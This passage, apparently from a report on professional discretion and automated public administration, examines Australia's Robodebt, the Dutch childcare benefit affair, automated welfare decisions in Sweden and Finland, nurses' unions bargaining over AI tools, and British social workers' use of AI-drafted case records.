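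Officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and at first withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman asked for any earlier advice, the officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the figures, although the plan had always included this. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Wilson had emailed colleagues about her concerns over averaging in January 2015, two years before she helped to hide the problem.

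In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system's rules reflected the law. According to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), senior Human Services officials "effectively co-wrote" the report. Ministers then cited it to anyone who said the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman was set up to check the departments, but it relied on them for its evidence, so its report ended up helping them defend the scheme.

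Some of Human Services' own lawyers had doubts. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel, told the Royal Commission that he had raised concerns in 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described departmental advice on averaging as "about as lame as you can get". Another departmental lawyer heard a barrister explain at a conference in July 2017 why averaging was unlawful, and sent a summary to Campbell. Holmes concluded that the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had dishonestly held back advice because she expected that senior managers would not want it. The anti-corruption commission later found that Musolino's conduct was not corrupt.

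Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, reports that Holmes found the in-house legal teams of both departments were "compromised". This weakens the case for expecting professional duties to protect clients, because lawyers have stronger duties of independence than social workers or job-centre counsellors and can lose their licence for breaking them. An in-house lawyer's only client is also her employer, which chooses what to ask her and what to do with the answer.

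The tax office had more leverage, because the scheme could not run without its data. In July 2017 one of its senior directors asked the Department of Human Services to discuss, by the following week, how it was using the data. Otherwise, the director said, the department should "cease and desist" until it gave assurances, but the scheme continued.

### Tribunal rulings and a draft that stayed a draft

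Unlike Taylor and the lawyers, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel a debt when a person appealed. Several did so on the ground that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services obeyed these rulings in each individual case, usually by looking for other evidence of the person's income, but it continued to average everyone else's.

A department that thinks a tribunal has misread the law should consider an appeal. Human Services disagreed with the rulings but did not refer them to Social Services for possible appeal, although the two departments' arrangements required it to. An appeal would have put the question before a higher level of the tribunal. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings, so people could not easily use earlier wins to support their own cases.

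In mid-2018 Human Services did refer one ruling to Social Services. The ruling, which relied on an article by Professor Carney, a former tribunal member, found that averaging was unlawful. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine someone's benefit entitlement. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it, and the government went on raising debts by averaging for another 15 months.

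### What ended Robodebt

Two people issued with debts took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department could have defended its method and got a ruling, but it chose to recalculate her debt as zero and hope that the case would end.

It also followed the government lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who confirmed in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, which Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration that her averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the responsible minister announced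 that the department would no longer raise debts solely by averaging.

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. Some people had gone without food, and some had killed themselves. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told reporters that the benefits agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She said she then could not afford medical care for her daughter.

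A class action settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had been unavailable to the people who settled, and in June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the gross savings of A$1.1 billion promised in the cabinet proposal. Payments were due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

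Individuals have faced few consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the anti-corruption commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission first decided to take no action, then reopened the matter after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It did not refer either to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not use their key admissions. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission has finished.

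### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Netherlands, officials still handled the cases, and the rule they applied caused most of the harm. The tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores but could not see why the model had picked them. For part of that time, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory.

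Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80% of it, and a mother can show only €1,900 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, she would be entitled to 80% of €9,900, which is €7,920, and would repay €80. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €8,000.

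Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the benefits department, reviewed its treatment of about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. In March 2017 she told her managers in a memo that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow her advice. The memo became widely known only in late 2020, when a parliamentary committee questioned her in public. Even if the managers had followed her advice, parents outside that group would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

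Parents could also go to court, but the judges mostly agreed with the tax office. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, treated the all-or-nothing rule as a requirement of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the tax office could reclaim a proportionate amount. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. A review by lower-court judges of their own work found that some had ruled in favour of parents, but most had followed the Council of State when they could have pushed back.

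The Council of State ended the rule when it reversed its position, after years of pressure from parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament. The tax office stopped using the risk model in 2020. That December the parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000, at a total cost of billions of euros. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating them.

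### Correcting a case and stopping a policy

Discretion lets a professional correct a case by changing the result for one person, but it hardly ever lets her stop a policy so that the organisation no longer produces that kind of result for anyone.

Scale explains part of the difference. From September 2016, Human Services sent out 20,000 Robodebt letters a week. If a compliance officer could properly investigate five cases a day, the department would have needed 800 officers to keep up. Corrections also go to the people who ask for them, but many people with false debts never received the letter or did not understand it.

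Correcting individual cases can even help a bad policy survive. Human Services staff had agreed in 2014 that reviews and appeals would deal with the risk of inaccurate debts, so each corrected debt could count as evidence that the safeguards worked. Reducing Masterton's debt to zero gave her what she was owed. If that had ended her case, the department would have avoided a ruling that protected everyone else. Social Services had predicted something like this in its 2014 advice, when it warned that the department could not let averaged debts "reach a tribunal".

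A warning can stop a policy only if it reaches somebody who can end the policy and would lose little by doing so. Even the honest managers of Robodebt were poor judges of these warnings, because they had promised the savings and, if they stopped the scheme, would have had to explain why they had gone ahead with it.

A professional's objection alone should not be enough to halt a policy, because staff can be wrong or may dislike what an elected government has decided. But independent lawyers could answer the narrower question Robodebt raised, which was whether the law allowed averaging. Clayton Utz, the government's litigation lawyers and the Solicitor-General all reached the same conclusion as the Social Services advice of 2014. A rule requiring outside legal review whenever in-house lawyers doubted a proposal's legality would probably have stopped the scheme in early 2015, at very little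 cost.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a remedy for each of the blocked warnings. The remedies differ in how much control managers would keep over a warning.

| Where the warning stopped | Recommended remedy | Does it get past the managers? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline complaints stayed inside Human Services | Better ways for staff to give feedback, which management reviews | No |
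| The cabinet proposal left out the legal advice | Attach any advice on whether the law must change | Yes, if the advice exists in writing |
| Clayton Utz's advice remained a draft | Finalise drafts within three months or record why not | No, but it leaves a record |
| The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings | Publish the significant ones | Yes |
| Officials misled the Ombudsman | A legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations | Partly, since officials still hold the documents |

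The remedy for people like Taylor is the weakest, because their feedback would still go to the management they were complaining about. The anti-corruption commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on cabinet proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman found in 2026 that the aged care department had not complied with two others.

The Dutch affair shows the limits of all these remedies. Parents could bypass the tax office's managers and appeal to independent judges, whose rulings were binding, but for years the judges made the same mistake as the officials. An outside check works only if the people who carry it out are willing to question the rule as well as its application to each case.

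## Caseworkers in Sweden and nurses in the United States: collective refusal

Colleen Taylor warned her managers about Robodebt, and the department carried on with the scheme after she retired. An employer finds it harder to carry on when most of an office objects together. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare management* (2020) reports that 12 of 16 social workers in Kungsbacka, a town in south-western Sweden, left in protest after the municipality introduced in 2018 a model built around automated decisions.

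### How Trelleborg automated income support

The model came from Trelleborg, a municipality of about 40,000 people in the far south. Swedish municipalities pay income support to people who cannot otherwise cover basic costs such as food and housing, and recipients in Trelleborg have to reapply every month. In 2017 Trelleborg became the first municipality to let software decide some of these applications. It named the software Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker.

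A first-time applicant meets a caseworker. In later months, if the person applies online, the software compares their income and expenses with the previous month's and checks them against records from seven agencies. It then applies fixed rules to approve or reject the application. If the person's situation has changed significantly, the software passes the application to a caseworker instead. By 2020 the software was deciding about one in three repeat applications.

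The municipality argued that everyone still got an individual assessment, because a caseworker met each new applicant and looked at any new circumstances. Caseworkers also judged whether people were available for work. But the software can only stop for a change it can detect. If a man becomes depressed and stops opening his post, but reports the same rent and lack of income as the month before, his application may look unchanged, and no caseworker has a reason to call him.

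Trelleborg said the main gain was time, which staff could spend meeting people instead of handling documents. It told AlgorithmWatch that decisions that used to take up to two days now took less than a minute. According to an account published by OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, handling times fell from ten days to one. The number of caseworkers handling applications fell from eleven to three.

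The municipality also said it was paying out less, which could mean that more people had found work or that some had stopped applying. About 450 people left income support in 2017, compared with about 168 five years earlier, but the municipality credited a wider employment programme as well as the software. Schlyter (2018), presenting for Trelleborg, said the programme reflected a choice of the "labour market perspective", which focused on self-sufficiency and getting people into a workplace first, over the "social perspective", which focused on the right to support.

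### Why the caseworkers in Kungsbacka left

Inger Grahn, a local union representative, gave AlgorithmWatch two reasons for the protest. The first was that the automated part of the model might be illegal. The law let municipal committees delegate decisions to an employee, and apart from Trelleborg and its lawyers, everyone who had assessed the question thought that this did not cover software. (State agencies had been free to automate decisions since 2018.)

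The second reason was organisational and had little to do with software. The model moved income support from the social services department to the department responsible for work. Caseworkers feared that if the municipality concentrated on getting people into jobs, it would overlook other problems in their lives, such as risks to a child's welfare.

Some of the 12 later came back, but most left for good. Kungsbacka went ahead with the reorganisation and introduced online applications in April 2019. It had not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, although the doubts about the law may have held it back as much as the resignations did.

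### What inspectors found after the resignations

Sweden's care inspectorate, IVO (2020), investigated Kungsbacka after clients complained. Its inspectors examined 13 selected files in the spring of 2019. Six contained no investigation of the client's needs, and four contained investigations written between 2009 and 2014. Staff had failed to consider the children's needs in all six households with children that the inspectors reviewed. Two files mentioned violence but did not show whether anyone had asked about it, assessed the risk or offered help.

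A manager told the inspectors that applicants normally met an employment officer, not the caseworker who decided their application. The officer assessed their ability to work but did not ask about their family or living situation. This was very close to what the caseworkers had predicted.

Automation is unlikely to have caused the failings, since the inspectors examined the files before Kungsbacka introduced online applications. The division of work between two units is a better explanation, because neither unit was responsible for talking to a client about her children. The resignations may have made things worse. The municipality reported staff turnover, mainly in the unit that decided applications, but the inspectorate gave no number in its decision and did not link the turnover to the failings. Some of the neglect also began before the model was introduced, as the out-of-date investigations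 show.

Clients told the inspectors that caseworkers were hard to reach and that staff sent them back and forth between the two units. Some did not know who their caseworker was. According to one complaint, the municipality had warned recipients that once the electronic system started, it would reject any application that was not filled in entirely correctly. The inspectorate found that Kungsbacka had set conditions for applying that went beyond the law, which requires officials to help people complete an unclear application.

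The municipality replied that uniform assessment made decisions fairer and more predictable. It said it did not look specifically into children's needs if a household needed help only briefly or the parents had not mentioned any particular need. In March 2019 it had sent all recipients contact details for their caseworker, and it was now training staff and improving access. The inspectorate still ordered it to explain by April 2020 how it would correct the failings.

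The resignations drew attention to a real danger but did not remove it. They may have delayed the automation, but the reorganisation, which posed the more immediate risk to children, went ahead. The caseworkers who left were also the people most likely to notice which families the new process was missing. A caseworker can threaten to resign only while she is still in the job, and after she leaves she can no longer correct a file or tell a manager what is in it.

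### The effort to see the code

The caseworkers' union, Akademikerförbundet SSR, also tried to find out how Trelleborg's software made decisions. Its chief economist, Simon Vinge, first asked the municipality in June 2018. He received some screenshots and a flow chart only after he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees public authorities, in September 2019. Vinge said he still did not know what would lead the software to refuse an application.

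The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code. Trelleborg argued that it was a trade secret, but an appeal court ruled in February 2020 that it was an official document, which the public has a right to see. The code contained 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently no longer in use. AlgorithmWatch found that nobody could interpret the rules with certainty without the data the software used. The files also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, which Trelleborg had failed to remove.

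Vinge concluded that having the code changed nothing. That is a little too pessimistic, because the ruling established that a municipality could not keep such rules secret simply by calling them a trade secret. But a caseworker or client needs to know which facts led to the refusal of a particular application and which of them she could correct. Trelleborg could have provided that information without publishing the code.

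### Whether the software made decisions stricter

The union's 2018 congress also resolved to press for a scientific study of the Trelleborg model, and the union then helped to fund Svensson's study, *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part", 2019). The study covered staff and managers but not clients, for lack of time. Lupita Svensson told AlgorithmWatch that Swedish decisions on income support had been moving from individual assessment towards general rules for 20 years. When municipalities automated the work, they copied their social workers' existing procedures, along with any bias in them.

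If that is right, a union that keeps the software out may still leave the stricter rules in place. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* ("Automating financial assistance"; Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. It compares 800 cases in four medium-sized municipalities, half from before support software was introduced and half from after. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, especially on requests for things outside the national standard benefit, but there was no significant link between the use of the software and the outcome of an application.

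Both results can be true if the municipalities became stricter for other reasons at about the same time, although the software could still have contributed in ways the analysis missed. But the study suggests that caseworkers who want to protect clients should examine the policy introduced with a tool at least as closely as the tool itself. It also found that the software took over only part of the staff's administrative work and that individual assessments still needed people.

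### Finland's attempt to keep individual assessment

Finland made the change that Kungsbacka's caseworkers feared, on a national scale. In 2017 it moved basic social assistance, the last-resort benefit, from municipal welfare offices to Kela, the national benefits agency. By 2022 people were submitting about 80% of applications online. Benefits officers decide them without meeting the applicant, using software that calculates the amount. Tuomola and Saikkonen's *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* analyses how the government and Kela tried to preserve individual judgement within this system.

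They concentrate on penalties. Under the rules in force until February 2026, Kela could reduce a person's assistance by up to 20% if they refused work or a training programme without good reason, and by up to 40% if they did so again. The law allows a reduction only if the person can still live with dignity and the reduction is not otherwise unreasonable. Each reduction can last at most two months. Suppose a woman receives €600 a month and misses a course. A 20% reduction would cost her €120 a month. An officer who learned that she had been looking after a sick child could reduce the payment by only 5% (€30), or not at all.

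Kela repeatedly changed its guidelines to its officers. In 2017 it told them that a reduction could be smaller if 20% or 40% was unreasonable, and that it would generally not apply a reduction that a municipal social worker considered unreasonable. In 2018 it told them that the reduced amount would carry over into later decisions by default, which conflicted with the two-month limit. By 2021 it was asking for "especially careful overall consideration of each case" and listing vulnerable groups.

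A 2022 reform was meant to bring back social workers' knowledge. Officers now had to consult social services before making a 40% reduction, but they still made the final decision. The August 2023 guidelines were more explicit than any earlier version about the need for discretion. They also removed the instructions on smaller reductions and required people to give their side in writing, although some had previously been able to do so by phone.

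In practice, officers have applied the reductions at flat rates, and the number of reductions rose significantly in 2023. Tuomola and Saikkonen suggest that the discretion may be "largely symbolic". They studied laws and guidelines and did not observe officers, so they cannot show how often an officer considered a smaller reduction and rejected it. But officers who used their discretion freely would be unlikely to choose the same two percentages so consistently.

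The obstacle in Finland was mostly a lack of information. An officer who has only income figures and a short written reply cannot judge whether a penalty is unreasonable, and legal limits on sharing data kept Kela from seeing social services' records. Telling her to consider the whole person does not help if she never meets the person. The social workers who might have known more could advise her, but they had lost the power to decide. Staff can resist such a change much more easily before the work moves to another agency than they can recover their role afterwards.

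### Why nurses bargain over software

American nurses have tried to influence such decisions without leaving their jobs. Their unions have objected to tools that score patients, set staffing levels and monitor care. In 2025 and 2026 some of these unions won contract terms on AI, including in the settlements that ended strikes at New York hospitals in 2026.

A nurse might need a union as well as the right to override a score when software determines staffing. Suppose the software estimates that each of 18 patients on a ward needs two hours of nursing during a 12-hour shift. That makes 36 hours, so the hospital schedules three nurses. If three of the patients are confused and each needs four more hours, the ward needs 48 hours of nursing, or a fourth nurse. A nurse who sees this can spend more time with those three patients only by taking it from the other 15. Even if she judges each patient's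 needs correctly, the ward will still be one nurse short unless the hospital changes the schedule.

A contract can deal with the schedule, but its wording matters. A right to be told about new software gives the union time to object but a nurse nothing to rely on during a shift. A clause that lets her follow her own judgement when she disagrees with a tool is more useful, provided she can act at once. American employees who think an order breaks their contract usually have to obey it and file a grievance later, and by then a patient who is getting worse may already have been harmed.

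The clause would also have to cover how managers measure a nurse's work. A hospital could allow every override and then question the nurses who made the most, much as naviHealth's managers reportedly questioned staff who kept trying to extend stays. A contract could forbid managers to use override counts in discipline or appraisals, and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. It could also require the hospital to change staffing when nurses on a ward repeatedly find the scores too low.

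Nurses may not use such a clause even after winning it. Polish job-centre counsellors had a formal right to disagree but hardly ever used it. A union could check whether its clause works by recording how often nurses go against a tool, how managers respond and how the patients fare. If nurses report many bad scores to one another but hardly ever invoke the clause, they probably do not trust it to protect them.

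### Jobs and patients

Employers can reasonably object that unions exist to protect their members. After Trelleborg's staff cuts, social workers elsewhere had good reason to dislike the model even if it served clients well. Svensson said many of them saw the software as a threat to their profession. A nurses' union that demands more staff also gets more members. Clients and patients take no part in the negotiations, and a union could accept a weaker clause on patient safety in return for a larger pay rise.

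But people with a stake in a decision can still be right about it, so it makes more sense to check a union's claims about a tool than to dismiss them because of who is making them. Kungsbacka's caseworkers said the model could miss children's needs, and inspectors later found files in which staff had failed to consider those needs. Most of the 12 also gave up the jobs they might have been expected to protect, although some may have found similar work easily.

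A union's demands also give some indication of whose interests it is serving. A demand for no redundancies mainly protects staff. SSR's request for an explanation of how the software decides would have helped clients at least as much as staff, because clients could have used the explanation to appeal. Publishing a tool's errors would help patients even if it showed that the tool was more accurate than the nurses, so a union that demands publication risks its own members' interests.

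The strongest reason to accept this mixture of motives is that without collective action, professionals usually have to object alone. A manager can move one stubborn nurse to another ward or wait for her to leave, as Taylor's department did. Losing 12 of 16 social workers is a much bigger problem for an office. Collective action also spreads the risk, so a nurse who thinks a score is wrong doesn't have to decide alone whether protecting that patient is worth losing her job.

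The same strength makes collective refusal a poor way to correct individual mistakes. A strike or mass resignation interrupts care for everyone, including patients for whom the tool works well, and the most dependent people are the least able to go elsewhere. Bargaining before the employer buys the software avoids much of this harm, because the two sides can agree on a trial, decide what evidence would end it and keep experienced staff in place while it runs.

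## Social work records drafted by AI: what the worker can still check

Kungsbacka's caseworkers quit over a plan built around automated decisions, but British social workers have been much more welcoming to software that writes up their work. The software records a conversation with a client, transcribes it and drafts the case note or assessment. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies the effects of AI on society, reports in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that 85 councils were using one such product in 2025.

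A social worker who uses the software still decides for herself what a family needs. But her manager, the next social worker and perhaps a judge will rely on the record, and most of them were not at the visit.

### How a visit becomes a record

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* explains that some products only produce a transcript, while others also summarise it, recommend actions or fit the text into a council's standard documents. A product that does most of these things can change the record at every stage.

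| Stage | What happens | How the record can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The worker asks for consent and records the conversation | The microphone misses a child's expression, the state of the kitchen and a remark at the front door |
| Transcription | Software turns the speech into text | It mishears accents, names and technical terms |
| Summary | A language model selects and rewords parts of the transcript | It omits a fact, adds one that nobody mentioned, or makes a problem look bigger or smaller |
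| Formatting | The software sorts the text under the headings of the council's form | A remark ends up apart from the question that prompted it |
| Editing | The worker corrects the draft and approves it | She overlooks an error or accepts wording she would not have chosen |

Social workers who used these tools described drafts that looked reliable at first but had missed, misread or invented information. Rothera and Macdonald (2025) report this in *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, a study for Social Work England, the profession's regulator. One system lets the worker tag a moment during the visit, such as a child's reaction, and reminds her to describe it when she edits the draft.

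Some workers don't record the visit and instead dictate their own account on the way to the next one. This is safer in one respect, because the worker has already chosen what matters and the software can only distort her account of it. But she may forget something that a recording would have caught.

### How one sentence can change a family's file

A mother might tell a social worker, "Some weeks I skip dinner so the kids can eat, until the money comes in on Friday." The software might draft this as "Mother reported that the family sometimes misses meals before payday."

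Most readers of the draft would think that the children go hungry too, and nobody could tell from it that the mother skips meals so that they can eat. The draft is not exactly false, since she is part of the family and does miss meals, but a sentence of about the same length would have avoided the confusion: "Mother said she sometimes skips dinner before payday so that the children can eat."

The social worker could easily miss the difference. She remembers who skipped dinner, so she reads the sentence with that in mind and it seems right.

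Six months later, a teacher reports that one of the children has come to school hungry. A different social worker opens the file, finds the sentence and takes it as a sign that the problem is old. She writes in her assessment that there is a history of missed meals, and a lawyer copies this into a statement for the court. Three documents now seem to support one another, but all of them depend on the same badly worded summary.

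### Checking a text against memory

A social worker who doubts an AI-drafted record may have only her memory of the conversation to check it against, and she will remember it less well if she has made two more visits since. By contrast, a child protection worker can check a doubtful risk score against the caller's account and the family's records, as hotline staff in Allegheny County did.

Later readers can't even make this check. They know that a risk score comes from software, but an approved case note looks like the social worker's own account. If the file doesn't show which parts the software wrote, readers have no particular reason to doubt those parts.

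Writing the note can also be part of working out what is going on in a family. A social worker who had tried the software told Rothera and Macdonald that "you can get an assessment written without thinking about it", and preferred to write without it. One employer had set its tool to leave blank the section for the social worker's analysis of a home visit, so that she had to write it herself. The rule is sensible, but her analysis may still depend on the description above it. If the description leaves out why the mother skipped dinner, a worker who relies on it a week later may leave that out of her analysis too.

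Keeping the recording would let later readers check the note against it. A developer of social work systems worried that in a dispute people would trust the transcript over the worker who had corrected it. That is a good reason not to treat the transcript as authoritative, but anyone could still check what the client said by listening to the recording. Privacy is a stronger objection, because families may not want a council to store hours of their conversations. A council could give the client a few weeks to read and dispute the note, then delete the recording.

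### The evidence on time saved

The British government's preferred figures come from a pilot in adult social care at Swindon Borough Council. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that the AI tool cut administrative time by 63%. The average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5 hours, and the assessment conversation shortened from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes.

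On these figures, the person being assessed got an hour less of the social worker's attention, although the announcement presents the pilot as evidence that AI gives staff more time for people. The conversation may have been shorter because the worker no longer had to stop and take notes, in which case the client lost little. The shorter conversation may also have left less time for the client to mention a problem that was not on the form. The announcement doesn't say which happened, and it gives no sample size, comparison group or count of errors.

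The other evidence is mostly social workers' own estimates. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published in Professional Social Work, reports that one worker said AI had halved their workload and another said they could see four times as many people a month. Others had stopped working at weekends or late at night.

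Some of the benefits are hard to measure in hours saved. Rothera and Macdonald heard from social workers with dyslexia or ADHD who called the tools "transformative", including one who had nearly left the profession several times because of the paperwork. Another, who has dyslexia, no longer had to concentrate on taking notes during visits. A child told this worker that the visit had been better because the worker "really looked at me". A worker who isn't taking notes may also notice things that an audio recording would miss.

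People's estimates of the time they save can be wrong. A review by Iriss, a Scottish charity that supports social services, describes research on American-style report-writing software for police, which did not make officers faster even though they thought it did. The result may not apply to social workers, who do a different job, but it is a good reason to time their work instead of relying on their estimates. Rothera and Macdonald could not establish how much time social workers saved after checking and editing, or how they used the time saved. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, a 2025 report on children's social care, warns against assuming that workers will use this time as employers expect.

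### Errors and how carefully workers look for them

One social worker in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study found that a draft indicated a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The worker removed this before it reached the case note, so checking can work. But another worker described a child's file in which a colleague had left wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat, which shows that some workers approve drafts they have barely read.

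According to Parker, workers spent anywhere from a few minutes to hours checking a draft. Some of this variation must reflect the length of the document, but the researchers found no agreement on how much checking was enough.

One employer in Rothera and Macdonald's study reviewed 20 cases in which staff had used AI and found that some records lacked critical information. The study does not report how many records were affected, or whether the omissions affected anyone's care. The employer developed stricter checks in response. Another team began meeting for 15 minutes to go through drafts together and look for patterns in what the software missed. This takes little time and gives workers feedback they would not get alone.

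Rothera and Macdonald also surveyed social workers in March 2025. Of the 155 who answered a question about unsupervised use, 37 (24%) had used generative AI without direction from their employer. The true share may be higher, because some focus group participants said colleagues were reluctant to admit it. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the profession. But a council that checks only its official tool will miss drafts made with other tools, including free chatbots into which some workers had pasted case records.

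Only 38% of social workers in the survey felt confident that generative AI could complete the tasks they gave it. Rothera and Macdonald find this reassuring, because a study of other office workers linked greater confidence in AI to less critical thinking. But as drafts improve, workers will probably trust them more and get less practice at spotting errors, so they may miss a larger share of the few errors that remain.

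Even a small share of missed errors matters when a council approves thousands of drafts. If one draft in 50 contains a serious error and workers catch nine out of ten of these, one approved record in 500 still contains a serious error. A council that approves 50,000 drafts a year would add 100 such records to its files. These figures are invented, and neither study measured the real ones.

Social workers cannot detect some errors by reading a single record. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports research which found that Gemma, a language model from Google, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. A social worker reading that a woman "manages well despite her difficulties" cannot tell whether the model would have described a man with the same difficulties as disabled. The worker's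 council could find out by running the same notes through the tool twice, changing only the person's sex, and comparing the summaries. The research tested one model, and others may do better or worse.

AI drafts should be judged against the notes that tired social workers write without help, which also contain mistakes and omissions. Parker accepts that AI drafts may be as good or better. One team that piloted AI found that supervisors were sending back fewer reports for revision. The reports may have improved, or fluent prose may have made their faults harder to see. To find out, somebody would have to compare both kinds of note with recordings of the same visits.

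### What the rules ask of councils and workers

On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care in England. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), issued jointly by the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care, is mainly for councils and comes with a short guide for practitioners. It sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and gives practical advice.

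The guidance fills a gap, because many of the workers and employers in Rothera and Macdonald's study had been unsure what they were allowed to do. When it came out, Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children, said that organisations must take responsibility for how they govern, introduce and support AI. But the guidance is non-statutory, so it does not by itself give councils new legal duties. The two departments call it a foundation and expect to add to it.

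Social workers already answer to a regulator for the accuracy of their records. Sutton Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a manual for its staff, states that Social Work England's professional standards apply when social workers use AI. Those standards require them to be accountable for their practice and to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records, with no exception for text written by software.

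The British Association of Social Workers, the profession's membership body, published guidance in 2025 asking employers to use generative AI to make room for relationship-based work, not to justify higher caseloads or redundancies, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*. The association cannot sanction a council that ignores the guidance, though it can campaign for it. Social Work England can stop a social worker from practising, but it does not regulate her employer's choice of software.

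Councils have some legal responsibility, because data protection law requires them to keep personal information accurate. But when a note is wrong, the easiest person to identify is the social worker who approved it.

### Whether the worker should answer for the draft

The usual position is that the software only assists and the social worker remains accountable. Many social workers agree. The institute's study found that they took full responsibility for the tools but differed considerably over their reliability, according to a summary in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

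A good argument for this position is that the social worker was at the visit, can change any word of the draft and can usually decide to write the note herself. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to read the draft. A client who finds that her file wrongly records suicidal thoughts also needs a named person to correct it, and a supplier who has never met her is poorly placed to do that.

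But the argument assumes that the worker has time to check. Christian Kerr's *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work* (2023) predicted that employers would fill the hours saved with more assessments, leaving less time to review the drafts. One manager in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study did want to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one.

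Swindon's figures give an idea of what that could mean. Suppose a social worker has a 7.5-hour day and each visit requires an hour's travel. Before the tool, a visit with a 1.5-hour conversation and a 4-hour write-up took 6.5 hours. With the tool, the write-up takes 1.5 hours, so the same visit takes 4 hours. Two visits would take 8 hours, half an hour more than her working day, even without emails or calls. To fit in the second visit, she would have to either cut each write-up by 15 minutes, probably by checking less carefully, or shorten the conversations. If she shortened both to 30 minutes, as in Swindon, she would finish in 6 hours.

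Most of the social workers Parker's colleagues interviewed were not yet in this position. They decided for themselves when to use the tools and what to do with the time they saved, although one team leader thought targets could change this. Higher caseloads are a plausible risk, but the study does not show that they are common yet. Parker recommends that councils protect part of the saved time for reviewing drafts, which would be much easier to agree on now than after managers have built the savings into their budgets.

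Responsibility for an error should depend on who could have prevented it. If a worker has enough time to check a note and approves it with the wrong child's name, she is responsible. If she misses the error because her manager has doubled her visits, the manager shares the responsibility. Blaming her alone would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. If the software regularly plays down women's needs, the council and the supplier should answer for it, because no worker could have seen the pattern from her own cases alone.

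Councils could make this division possible by recording which tool and version produced each draft, what the worker changed and how many drafts she had to approve that day. Managers might be tempted to use the same records to rank staff by speed, so a council would need to promise not to use them that way. Some workers in Rothera and Macdonald's study already feared closer monitoring and higher performance targets.

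### Giving social workers and clients a say

Many social workers get a tool only after others have chosen it and decided what counts as success. Managers told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers they were under pressure to show savings. One social worker said colleagues discussed the time saved by the tool more often than the quality of the notes. Parker reports that tight budgets push councils towards quick pilots and sometimes reduced procurement checks, and that buyers lack detailed information comparing products on accuracy or bias.

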